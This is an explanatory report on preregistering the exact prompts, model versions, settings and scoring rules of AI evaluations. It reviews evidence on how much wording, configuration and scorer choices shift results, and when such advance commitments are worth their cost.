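# Preregistering prompts and sampling plans in AI evaluation: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

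## What it means to fix an AI evaluation in advance

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model questions or tasks, scores the answers, and draws a conclusion about the model from the scores. Preregistering a study means recording its questions, methods and analysis in a time-stamped place before collecting its data, so that readers can later compare the plan with the report. Clinical researchers and psychologists have preregistered studies for years, and a growing number of people argue that AI evaluators should too.

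AI evaluation allows an unusually strict form of preregistration. A language model's input is text, so an evaluator can commit to the exact prompts in advance instead of describing them. This exact-prompt commitment should be paired with a sampling plan, which fixes in advance which questions to use, how many answers to collect, at what settings, and when to stop. An evaluator who needs to keep the questions secret for a while can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file containing them, and release the file later.

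### One small evaluation, from prompt to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can calculate medicine doses. The evaluator writes 50 multiple-choice questions, called items. Each item gives a patient's weight and a prescribed amount per kilogram, and offers four possible doses. The model receives each item as part of a longer text, called the prompt. The prompt starts with a system message, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation ("You assist a hospital pharmacist"). It then gives directions for answering ("End with a single letter"), perhaps two solved examples, and finally the question.

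The model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one. Decoding settings control the draw. At a low temperature the software nearly always takes the most probable piece, and a higher temperature makes less probable pieces more likely to be drawn. Another setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most probable pieces whose probabilities together reach p. Because the software draws each piece, the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in *Best Practice* (2026) that some variation remains even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider's servers batch requests. The evaluator therefore puts every item to the model four times, so the run yields 200 answers. Each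 of the four answers to an item is called a repeat.

A scorer gives each answer a mark. Here it can be a short program that finds the final letter and compares it with the key. For open-ended questions, which have many possible right answers, the scorer is often a second language model that follows a written marking scheme.

Suppose 148 of the 200 answers are right. The model got 29 items right on all four repeats, 5 on three, 7 on two, 3 on one, and 6 on none. The evaluator now has to choose one of several ways to reduce these results to a single number.

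| Rule for combining the repeats | Count | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all answers | 148 of 200 answers | 74% |
| An item counts if at least one answer is right | 44 of 50 items | 88% |
| An item counts only if all four answers are right | 29 of 50 items | 58% |

Each rule can be defended. The one that gives 88% suits a question about what the model can do at its best, and the one that gives 58% suits a pharmacist who wants to know whether to rely on it. The Network warns evaluators that the choice among such rules affects what they are measuring. Statisticians call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible decisions that a researcher can change, knowingly or not, until a wanted result appears. The evaluator could also drop an item that turns out to be ambiguous, accept "25 mg" where the scoring program was set to look for "B", or reword an instruction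 the model kept ignoring to try to get the model to follow it. Any of these changes might improve the test, but a reader who sees only "88%" cannot tell whether the evaluator picked the rule before the run or after working out all three numbers.

A preregistration can settle that if it is specific enough to rule out two of the three, but "We will measure accuracy" leaves all three open.

The evaluator can still develop the prompts and settings in a trial run, called a pilot, before fixing the plan and starting the main run. The pilot should use different items from the main run. The Network considers tuning a prompt on the same items that produce the final score to be among the most common and consequential mistakes evaluators make when they try to draw out a model's full ability.

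### Where preregistration comes from

Medical researchers set up the first registries of clinical trials in the 1960s, mainly to help recruit participants. Preregistration in its present sense began in 1974, when Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology who edited the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a model under which experimenters would define their problem, state their hypotheses and outline the experiment before starting it. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) recount this history in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. They add that the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, requires researchers to register every clinical study in a public database before they recruit the first subject, a rule that not everyone follows.

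Psychologists adopted preregistration after a run of failures to replicate published experiments. Medicine had similar failures. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, name small experiments, noisy measurements and the misuse of significance tests as the causes that have drawn most attention. A significance test calculates how often data at least as striking as these would turn up if there were no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant when that figure is below 5%. This error rate is tolerable for one test, but if a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who tries analyses until one passes, and then reports that one, is p-hacking, even if every number in the resulting paper is correct.

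A related habit is hypothesising after the results are known, for which the social psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the acronym "harking". The researcher finds a pattern in the results and writes the paper as though the study had set out to test for it. Søgaard and colleagues distinguish harking from fishing, in which the researcher keeps the hypothesis and changes the experiment. In their example, Ann and Bob both expect a certain training technique to beat its rivals, but a rival wins on the first three datasets. Ann harks by publishing the rival's win as though she had expected it. Bob fishes by trying more datasets until he has three on which his favourite comes first. Bob does more damage, because his conclusion is probably false, while Ann's may well be true.

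Both have blurred the line between confirmatory and exploratory work. Researchers fix a confirmatory analysis before seeing the data, to guard against false positives. They choose an exploratory analysis afterwards, to avoid missing something, and its findings need a fresh test. If the evaluator in the dose example notices after the run that most of the model's errors concern small children, that is worth reporting. But chance can produce this kind of pattern in 50 items, so the next step is a new set of paediatric questions with its own plan. Preregistration permits such exploration and lets readers see which findings are confirmatory and which are exploratory.

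A researcher can run an experiment, search the literature for a published hypothesis that fits the outcome, and cite it as the one under test. Whether that hypothesis came before or after the data depends on how "before" and "after" are defined. A dated plan removes most of this ambiguity because it records the hypothesis the researcher had in mind on that date.

### The idea reaches language research

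Van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argued for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, and found four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a preregistration. They drafted a list of questions for researchers to answer before an experiment, covering the hypothesis, what varies between conditions, how they will measure the outcome, the parameter settings, the data and the analysis. A second list, for error analysis, covers which kinds of mistake researchers expect to find and how they will choose the outputs to read. Neither list includes a request for the text that the model receives.

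They also urged journals to adopt registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before any results exist and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are, so a null result is as likely to appear as a success. They acknowledged that researchers cannot foresee everything, so plans have gaps that leave room for choice. They also acknowledged that a registry cannot stop a dishonest researcher from filing several plans, or from filing one after the study is over.

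Søgaard and colleagues answered two years later with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart imagines the physician Hippocrates with ten wounded soldiers and two hypotheses, one about the heart and one about the brain. Hippocrates takes a first look, sees that only the brain hypothesis holds up, and registers that one. His prediction is worthless because he has already seen the result, and the failed heart hypothesis goes unreported. Zeny replies that researchers should register before they collect data. Socart objects that few NLP papers introduce new data, so under that rule each dataset would support only one registered study.

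This last objection has less force for AI evaluation than for the research Socart had in mind. The test items may be old and public, but the data are the model's answers, and for a new model those do not exist until somebody runs the test. The plan therefore has a clear deadline, much as a clinical trial's plan must be in place before the first patient enters. The Hippocrates problem, however, is worse for AI evaluation. A doctor cannot easily run a whole trial in private and then register it, but an evaluator with access to the model can put 50 questions to it, look at the answers, and file a plan the same day.

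Socart also worries that a badge for preregistration would push researchers towards safe studies with predictable outcomes and away from open-ended work. Zeny would welcome that push. The worry seems fair for evaluation, where much of the useful work means probing a model to see what goes wrong. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had already offered a sensible answer by saying that exploratory research does not need preregistration as long as researchers call it exploratory.

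Hofman and colleagues extended the proposal to predictive modelling, where researchers train a model on some data and measure how well it forecasts the rest. Their protocol has two stages. Before any training, researchers write down the question, the outcome they will predict, the metric and the baselines for comparison. They register again before they open the test data, which they may use only once. Hofman and colleagues then had practising machine-learning researchers try the template on an example exercise, and concluded that several of them might have produced biased estimates without it. This is only suggestive evidence from a small set of interviews.

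Their best argument is an example from earlier work on predicting how widely a social media post will spread. If researchers ask whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, their model can be right almost 100% of the time. If they ask how many re-posts it will get, the same model specification, with the same data, explains about 35% of the variation. Very few posts reach ten re-posts, so a model can score close to perfectly on the first question by nearly always predicting no. A researcher under pressure to publish would be tempted to report the first result and leave out the second.

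### Construct validity and reproducibility

The re-posts example has a second problem that a registered plan would not fix. If the researchers had committed to the ten-re-post question from the start, the near-100% figure would be a legitimate confirmatory result, but it would still be poor evidence that they can predict what spreads.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that an evaluator makes about an ability or trait. In the dose example, the claim is that the model can work out doses. Each item states the weight and the rate plainly and gives four options, one of them correct. A model might do well by discarding implausible options, yet fail with a real patient's chart, where nobody has set out the relevant numbers. Reproducibility is whether someone else can run the same evaluation and get about the same result. Another laboratory could get 74% every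 time with the same prompts and settings, and the claim about doses would be no better supported. An evaluation with excellent items can also be hard to reproduce because nobody kept the prompt.

Committing to exact prompts helps reproducibility a good deal once the evaluator publishes them, because another laboratory then has most of what it needs to repeat the evaluation. It does little for construct validity. At most, it forces the evaluator to state the construct early, which the Network recommends anyway, and so gives critics a definite claim to dispute.

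### Who asks for it, and who does it

Official bodies have begun to recommend preregistration, though so far only in passing. On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It invited comments until the end of March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A benchmark is a standard set of items that many evaluators reuse. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), one of the draft's central recommendations is that evaluators begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. A preregistration starts with the same information but also has a time stamp. In July 2026 the International Network was still linking to this first draft.

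In a funding application on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, a developer of software for time-stamping evaluation criteria reports that the NIST draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration by name. The applicant, who has a stake in the matter, also reports that a 48-author paper on frontier AI auditing recommends preregistering evaluation protocols before the results are known.

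The Network, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, goes further in its July guidance. Its glossary says preregistration is "considered best practice" in AI evaluation, and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before work with the model begins. Two omissions weaken this endorsement. The guidance's step-by-step instructions, which run from choosing a benchmark to debugging the run, don't include preregistration. The glossary also describes internal sign-off without mentioning a public record or a time stamp, so an evaluator could follow it fully and leave an outsider nothing to check.

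It is hard to say how many evaluators preregister. The commonly cited figure comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that gathers published evaluation results and shows readers what the reports leave out. In June 2026 the system held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Each record has a field for a link to a preregistration, and that field was filled for 0.0% of benchmarks.

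The 0.0% figure is accurate, but it does not measure how often people preregister. Reuel and colleagues say that their cards deliberately leave out commitments made before a run, which they think belong in separate preregistration systems. They name PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for preregistering AI evaluations, as one to link to in future. The only other field at 0.0% records whether a benchmark is still maintained. They explain that their software does not extract this information, so developers have to volunteer it, and the preregistration field may well be empty for a similar reason. The figure also counts benchmarks, whereas researchers preregister individual studies, and one benchmark may serve hundreds of studies. It does show that readers of this large public collection will find no link from a score to a preregistered plan.

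Some evaluators surely have plans they don't publish. The Manifund applicant acknowledges that one assurance firm objected to the whole project, saying the firm's assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. The applicant also read 29 published case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, whose participants are asked in writing to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the rule for passing in only 3. Although the applicant has a stake in the result, the count is consistent with the view that evaluators may decide things beforehand but rarely let outsiders see what they decided.

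*Evaluation Cards* has firmer evidence that run settings often go unreported. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 93.9% lack the temperature and 95.6% lack the maximum answer length. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which a model's developer and an outside party had both reported results on the same benchmark. The outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed for a re-run, and the developers had filled in none. Some of the gap may come from the leaderboards that supply the system's data. But with records this incomplete, even a reader who had the registered plan could seldom check whether the evaluator had followed it.

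## How far results move when the prompt is left open, and when fixing it is worth the cost

An evaluator who chooses the prompt after seeing the answers has some freedom to choose the conclusion. The more the results change with the wording, settings or scoring, the greater that freedom is. Several research groups have measured these changes and found shifts ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

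### One experiment, 2,430 versions

People who hear a number before making an estimate tend to guess closer to that number. If you ask someone whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres, and then how long it is, you will usually get a higher answer than if you had mentioned 500. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is one of their most reliable findings.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models do the same. She wanted to see how much the answer depends on the design of the experiment, so she crossed six choices that a researcher might reasonably make in different ways:

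- nine models, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none)
- three anchor distances (low, medium or high)
- three ways of delivering the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the question, or in passing)
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep them or drop them)

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each, she calculated an anchoring index, following a 1995 paper by Jacowitz and Kahneman. The index is usually the difference between estimates made after a high anchor and after a low one, divided by the difference between the two anchors. Zero means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Vaccaro's results ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

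A researcher could therefore pick three models from three families and truthfully report that all of them show human-like anchoring. The result would look like a robustness check, but another choice of models and prompts would have supported the claim that language models don't anchor at all.

Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative, and it has limits. Some of the six choices change the experiment in ways that should affect the result. A distant anchor may have a stronger effect than a near one, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from five different questions. We also can't tell from the range how many specifications fall near its ends. Still, a reader who sees only one of the 2,430 specifications can't tell where in the range its result falls.

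### Where the choices arise

Vaccaro also lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in such experiments, grouped into seven stages. The right-hand column below applies each stage to the medicine-dose evaluation.

| Stage | Choices that Vaccaro lists | A possible case in the dose evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the model | Family, version, decoding settings, limits on length or time, base or fine-tuned model | Testing four models and reporting the two that did well |
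| Setting up its surroundings | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing of requests | Adding a calculator after seeing arithmetic slips |
| Writing the prompt | Wording, solved examples, amount of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions | Swapping the solved examples until the score rises |
| Designing the experiment | Tasks, items, number of answers per condition | Dropping the questions about small children |
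| Processing the answers | Parsing rules, refusals, validity checks, retries | Asking again whenever the model refuses |
| Analysing the results | Outcome measure, aggregation, statistical test, covariates, number of metrics, exclusions | Choosing among 74%, 88% and 58% |
| Reporting | Selective reporting, hypotheses written afterwards, undisclosed pilots | Leaving out eleven earlier prompts |

Twelve prompt wordings, three models, three temperatures and two ways of handling refusals make 216 versions of one evaluation. The published report will accurately name one model and one prompt but omit most of these versions.

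### The chance of a false positive

Suppose the evaluator wants to show that telling the model "You assist a hospital pharmacist" improves its doses, and suppose that in truth it makes no difference. If the evaluator runs k independent variants of the comparison, each tested at the 5% level, all of them correctly find nothing with probability 0.95ᵏ. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

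1 − 0.95ᵏ

With independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 prompt variants, 40% for 10, and 64% for 20, as in the earlier example of p-hacking. It first exceeds 95% at 59 variants.

Variants of an AI evaluation are rarely independent. They usually share the same items and often the same model, so a lucky set of items will inflate all their results together. At the extreme, 20 variants that always agree amount to a single test, and the chance of a false positive stays at 5%. Partial agreement puts the chance somewhere in between. For example, if the 20 test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, one-sided tests produce at least one false positive about 34% of the time. The formula therefore overestimates the risk for variants that resemble one another. It also assumes that each test has a 5% error rate, and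 it can badly underestimate the risk if the true rate is higher.

The same problem affects evaluators who report only a score and never run a significance test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave the American law-school admission test to eight reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Ku tested each model with three prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with a method to follow, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. On a test of 77 questions, one small model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% with the same prompts. The 17-point gap on the short test was mostly chance, but an evaluator who ran only that test could have reported 70% and published the prompt that produced it.

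### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often these choices lead to wrong conclusions. They use "LLM hacking", a play on "p-hacking", for any case in which a researcher's configuration of a large language model (LLM) produces a false finding, whether or not the researcher meant it to.

Baumann and colleagues studied text labelling, a common use of models in social science. A political scientist might have a model mark each sentence in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks that already had trusted labels, mostly from people. They ran 18 models on these tasks, with five to seven prompts per task and the temperature at zero, which produced 13 million labels. They then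 tested 2,361 hypotheses with the trusted labels and again with each configuration's labels, and counted an error whenever the two conclusions disagreed.

The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses where the trusted labels show a difference and those where they don't. Using GPT-4o, one of the better models tested, produced a difference in 26% of the cases where the trusted labels show none, about five times the rate a 5% test is supposed to allow. It missed 32% of the differences the trusted labels do show and got the direction wrong in another 4%. The trusted labels come from samples too, so conclusions based on them can also be wrong.

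Those odds apply to a researcher who picks a reasonable configuration without trying to cheat. Baumann and colleagues also checked whether a researcher searching for a particular wrong answer could find it among the configurations they had tried. Where there was no real difference, at least one configuration produced a significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where there was a real difference, at least one configuration hid it 98.1% of the time, and at least one reversed it 68.3% of the time. Restricting the search to the seven best models, which a reviewer might take as a sign of care, still allowed a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses.

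The 69.7% also shows that the variants are correlated. Seven models with at least five prompts each make 35 or more configurations, and each model has a false-positive rate between 26% and 30%. If the configurations' errors were independent, a search would succeed almost every time. It fails for about 30% of hypotheses because the configurations label the same texts and make many of the same mistakes.

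The evidence doesn't support blaming all this on wording. Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt contained solved examples, and whether it was detailed or brief, together accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the regression explained. The task and the closeness of the result to the 5% threshold mattered far more. So no style of prompt is reliably safe, and much of the opportunity to cheat comes from being able to choose among 18 models. An evaluator who commits to the exact prompt but not the model leaves a large part of the problem unsolved.

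Preregistration also can't remove accidental errors. A researcher who registers one configuration and keeps to it no longer searches among configurations, but still has roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering several configurations and reporting all of them, so that readers can see whether the results agree. They also found that using 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%, lower than with much larger sets that mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

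Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, found a similar spread when models answer surveys in place of people. He simulated 85 real participants under 252 configurations and measured the correlation between two psychological scales. The correlation was 0.26 among the real participants and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the configurations. In the most accurate configuration, raising only the temperature, from 1 to 1.5, moved the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

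Some of this is sampling noise, since there were only 85 people. When Cummins split the human data in half and used one half to predict the other, the typical error was 0.24, almost the same as the models' 0.26. But he got the full range from −0.40 to 0.78 even among configurations at temperature zero. When he re-examined a well-known published study using 66 alternative configurations, their correlations with the human pattern also varied widely, from 0.23 to 0.84.

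### How much wording still moves scores

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found early evidence that prompt format affects results by changing details such as separators and capital letters. The effect persisted with larger models, extra examples and instruction tuning, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat in 2024. These are old models, so the figures may not carry over to newer ones.

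*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, and grouped the alterations into four kinds. The table gives the drop in percentage points caused by the most harmful alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Added personas or other context | Paraphrase |
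|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models lose the most to typos and similar damage, which matter in deployment but which an evaluator would not choose to put in a prompt. The other three columns are closer to real choices of prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 loses less than two points in each. GPT-5 loses less than a point to extra symbols or blank lines, but about five to added context and nearly six to paraphrase. However, Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so they may have understated its usual stability. Letting Claude reason step by step only slightly reduced its average drop under the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

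A shift of a few points in score can change a ranking. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models before and after a single change to the prompt, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and blank lines around the prompt changed the rankings most. Evaluators therefore have more reason to fix the prompt when claiming that one model beats another than when claiming that a model scores around 80%.

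Some published figures look much more dramatic, and readers should check how they were calculated. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded each problem about 20 times on average. Phi-4, an open-weight model, scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded. Its reported worst case was 38.2%, counting a problem as correct only if the model solved the original and every rewording. Its best case was 99.2%, counting a problem as correct if the model solved any version, so neither score came from a single prompt. If each of 20 rewordings independently made a random 5% of the right answers wrong, only 36% would stay right under all 20, even though each rewording by itself would lower the score by about five points. This is the multiple-variants formula applied to questions instead of tests. Thakur and colleagues also used language models to write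 the rewordings, check that the answer had stayed the same, and mark the results, and they did not compare those judgements with people's.

The best counter-evidence comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. The study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when the scorer compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options. When a second model instead read the written answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from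 0.30 to 0.92.

This result is strong enough to change the practical advice, because a plan that fixes the exact wording of the prompt but leaves the scorer open may have fixed the less important of the two. It doesn't show that wording has no effect. Hua and colleagues had people mark Gemma-2's answers to a sample of hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates on only 52% of those questions. Averages can stay steady while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which matters to an evaluator whose claim rests on a few critical items.

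In some settings, strong models' results hardly change when the prompt does. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points across Ku's three prompts on the 1,037 questions, but both scored around 98%, which leaves little room for movement. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement across four wordings for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and large shifts for weaker open models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls sharply when the prompt includes even one solved example. It seems fair to conclude that wording matters less for the strongest models than it did in 2023, that it can still change the result of a close comparison, and that nobody can tell how much it matters in a new evaluation without trying several wordings. Most of this evidence comes from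 tests of ability. Whether safety evaluations are equally sensitive is a concern still to be tested, according to *EvalSafetyGap*.

Repeating the same prompt more times won't reveal how much the results depend on its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes from the same experimental data under two similar prompts. Each prompt gave stable lists across runs, but the two prompts' lists differed. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since the prompts varied slightly in emphasis. Still, an evaluator who had used only one of them would have seen consistent answers and no sign that the other would give a different list.

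### Two objections: cheap runs and open code

Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive. They wrote that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. A psychologist who wants to try a twentieth version of an experiment has to recruit and pay more participants and satisfy an ethics board, which limits the search even when nothing else does. Trying another version on a language model costs almost nothing, so something else has to limit the search. She compares this to meta-analysis, in which researchers pool the results of published studies. Reanalysing those studies also costs almost nothing, and registries for such reviews now have wide support because researchers have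 so many choices about which studies to include.

Vaccaro is right about any result reported as a single number from a single configuration. Horton and colleagues still have a point, because low cost also helps sceptics. Anyone can check whether a finding depends on one lucky prompt by trying ten others for a few dollars. This works only if someone runs the check and the model is still available in the same form.

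The second objection is that machine-learning researchers already publish their code, and that this is a better guarantee than a registered plan. Suppose the dose evaluator tries twelve prompts, keeps the one that scores 88%, and publishes the code for it. Other laboratories run the code and also get 88%, but that score is still the best of twelve. Vaccaro distinguishes between getting the same result from the same pipeline and having reason to believe that the result reflects something stable about the model. Open code supports the first, but the second also requires knowing what else the evaluator tried, which the final code doesn't contain. Reviewers with deadlines and researchers who must pay for their own runs are left to find this out, although the evaluator already knows it and could write it down.

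Registering a single prompt prevents selection, but the choice of prompt is still arbitrary, and the score may be peculiar to that wording. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of prompts, models and settings, along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. For the dose evaluation, that might mean testing five wordings and reporting every result. This takes five times as many runs, but the reader learns whether the wording mattered.

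### When to preregister

Preregistration takes time and sometimes commits an evaluator to an analysis that later looks like a poor choice. Its benefits are harder to measure. Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if preregistration reduced selective reporting. But the difference may also arise because researchers who volunteer to preregister are more careful to begin with. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison for AI evaluations on any scale.

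In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues recommend their protocol most strongly where the results will serve as evidence, as in audits, external reviews and high-stakes decisions. The people relying on such results usually did not produce them, and those who did may have a stake in the outcome. Carro and colleagues also point out that evaluators would have to do much of the work the protocol requires anyway, and that doing it before an expensive run can reveal that there are too few items to support the planned analysis.

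They consider the protocol counterproductive in three situations, including purely exploratory work, which has no fixed question to protect and only needs to be honestly labelled as exploratory, and evaluations on a very short timeline. The short-timeline exception makes sense for their full protocol, which has six phases with documentation at each. It makes less sense for a commitment to exact prompts, because the prompts and settings have to exist as files before the run can start, and saving a dated copy takes minutes. An evaluator with three days' access to an unreleased model may be rushed and also be producing evidence for an important decision. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has said that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations.

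The last exception is the routine test whose methods, metrics and decision rules are already standard. If everyone runs the same public prompt with the same scorer, a separate registration adds nothing because the standard already fixes those choices. A familiar benchmark name does not guarantee this, since two laboratories can use the same questions with different instructions, answer formats and scorers. Reuel and colleagues also found that published results usually omit the temperature. Evaluators who skip registration because a test is routine should be able to cite the published prompt, settings and scorer that standardize it.

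## Writing down the exact prompt and everything that travels with it

The prompt an evaluator writes in a plan is rarely all the model receives. Evaluation software assembles the parts, adds formatting, and sends the result to a particular version of a model at particular settings. Committing to an exact prompt does little good unless the evaluator also specifies each of these steps in advance, along with how the outputs will be scored.

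The easiest way to record the exact text is to build every prompt before the run and save the complete requests. The evaluator can do this in the medicine-dose evaluation because none of its 50 prompts depends on an earlier answer. Reading the prompts through before the run also catches mistakes, such as a blank where the patient's weight should be.

### The text the model reads

If a plan quotes the questions but leaves out the system message, the evaluator can add "Double-check all arithmetic" to that message later. When evaluators test a model through a consumer chat app, the provider usually adds its own system message, which they can't see and therefore can't register.

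Instructions about answer format can change the task. "End with a single letter" lets the model write out its reasoning first, whereas "Reply with a single letter" may prevent that. A plan that only states "we will ask for a letter" would allow either wording.

The plan needs to include the full text and order of any solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot examples. If it specifies only that two will be used, an evaluator who has written ten can still choose from 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. Across their 100 pairs of days, the second day was lower about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose the second day for 47% of pairs with a plain prompt and for 58% with a few solved examples. Some of that gap may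 be chance, but a researcher hoping to show that a diet had worked could try both prompts and report only the 58%.

Most evaluators write a template with placeholders and let software fill them in. The preregistration then has to include the template, the values, and the rule for inserting them. Thomas and colleagues shuffled which day appeared first, because models may favour one position. An evaluator who does this should also register the random seed, the number the software uses to generate the shuffle, so that others can reconstruct the text each model received.

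The input to a chat model also includes markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Commercial providers usually add these on their own servers. With an open-weight model, the evaluator's software adds them, and two programs may do it differently. The plan should therefore give the software's name and version or include the text with the markers in place.

The number of questions in each prompt matters too. Thomas and colleagues asked models whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of them to AI when given one review per prompt, but 13% when given ten per prompt and required to answer in a structured format.

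If the model can use tools, each tool's description is part of the prompt. "Evaluates arithmetic expressions" and "Use this for every dose calculation" could describe the same calculator, but the second would probably lead the model to use it more. If software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, Vaccaro asks researchers to specify which collection it searches and how it finds, filters and ranks documents.

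### Which model, at which settings

A product name can cover many versions of a model, so Vaccaro wants the full identifier ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4"). She also wants the decoding settings and the limits on answer length, time and retries. For open-weight models, she asks for a hash of the exact weights and a note of any quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so she asks for the date of access too. A plan can only give the intended dates, so the evaluator has to get the actual dates from logs.

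For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) wrote software that compared the model name the provider returned with the planned name after every call, and stopped the run if they differed. This catches a switch to another named version, but not a change to the model under the same name. Zhang's plan also called for a temperature of zero, but some providers don't let customers set the temperature. In those cases the software recorded the requested value and the model ran at the provider's default. A test call before registration would normally reveal this restriction, and the plan could then state the default instead.

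People who run models on their own or rented machines can also register the hardware. The registration behind *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) names the graphics card and its driver, permits one change to them before the first replication call, and requires the run to stop after any later change. This is reasonable where small numerical differences between machines can change an answer, but customers of a commercial provider cannot do it.

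### From the answer to the score

Suppose the correct option is B, 270 mg, and three answers end with "B.", "B) 270 mg" and "270 mg". An answer parser, the program that extracts the model's choice, might accept all three or none. The plan should include the parser itself, preferably with a few sample answers and the marks they should receive.

If a second model scores the outputs, its details need to be recorded as fully as those of the model under test. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format for evaluations that use language models as judges, calls for the judge's family, version, size, access date, sampling settings and final prompts. It notes that studies often say only that they used "ChatGPT" or an "off-the-shelf" model.

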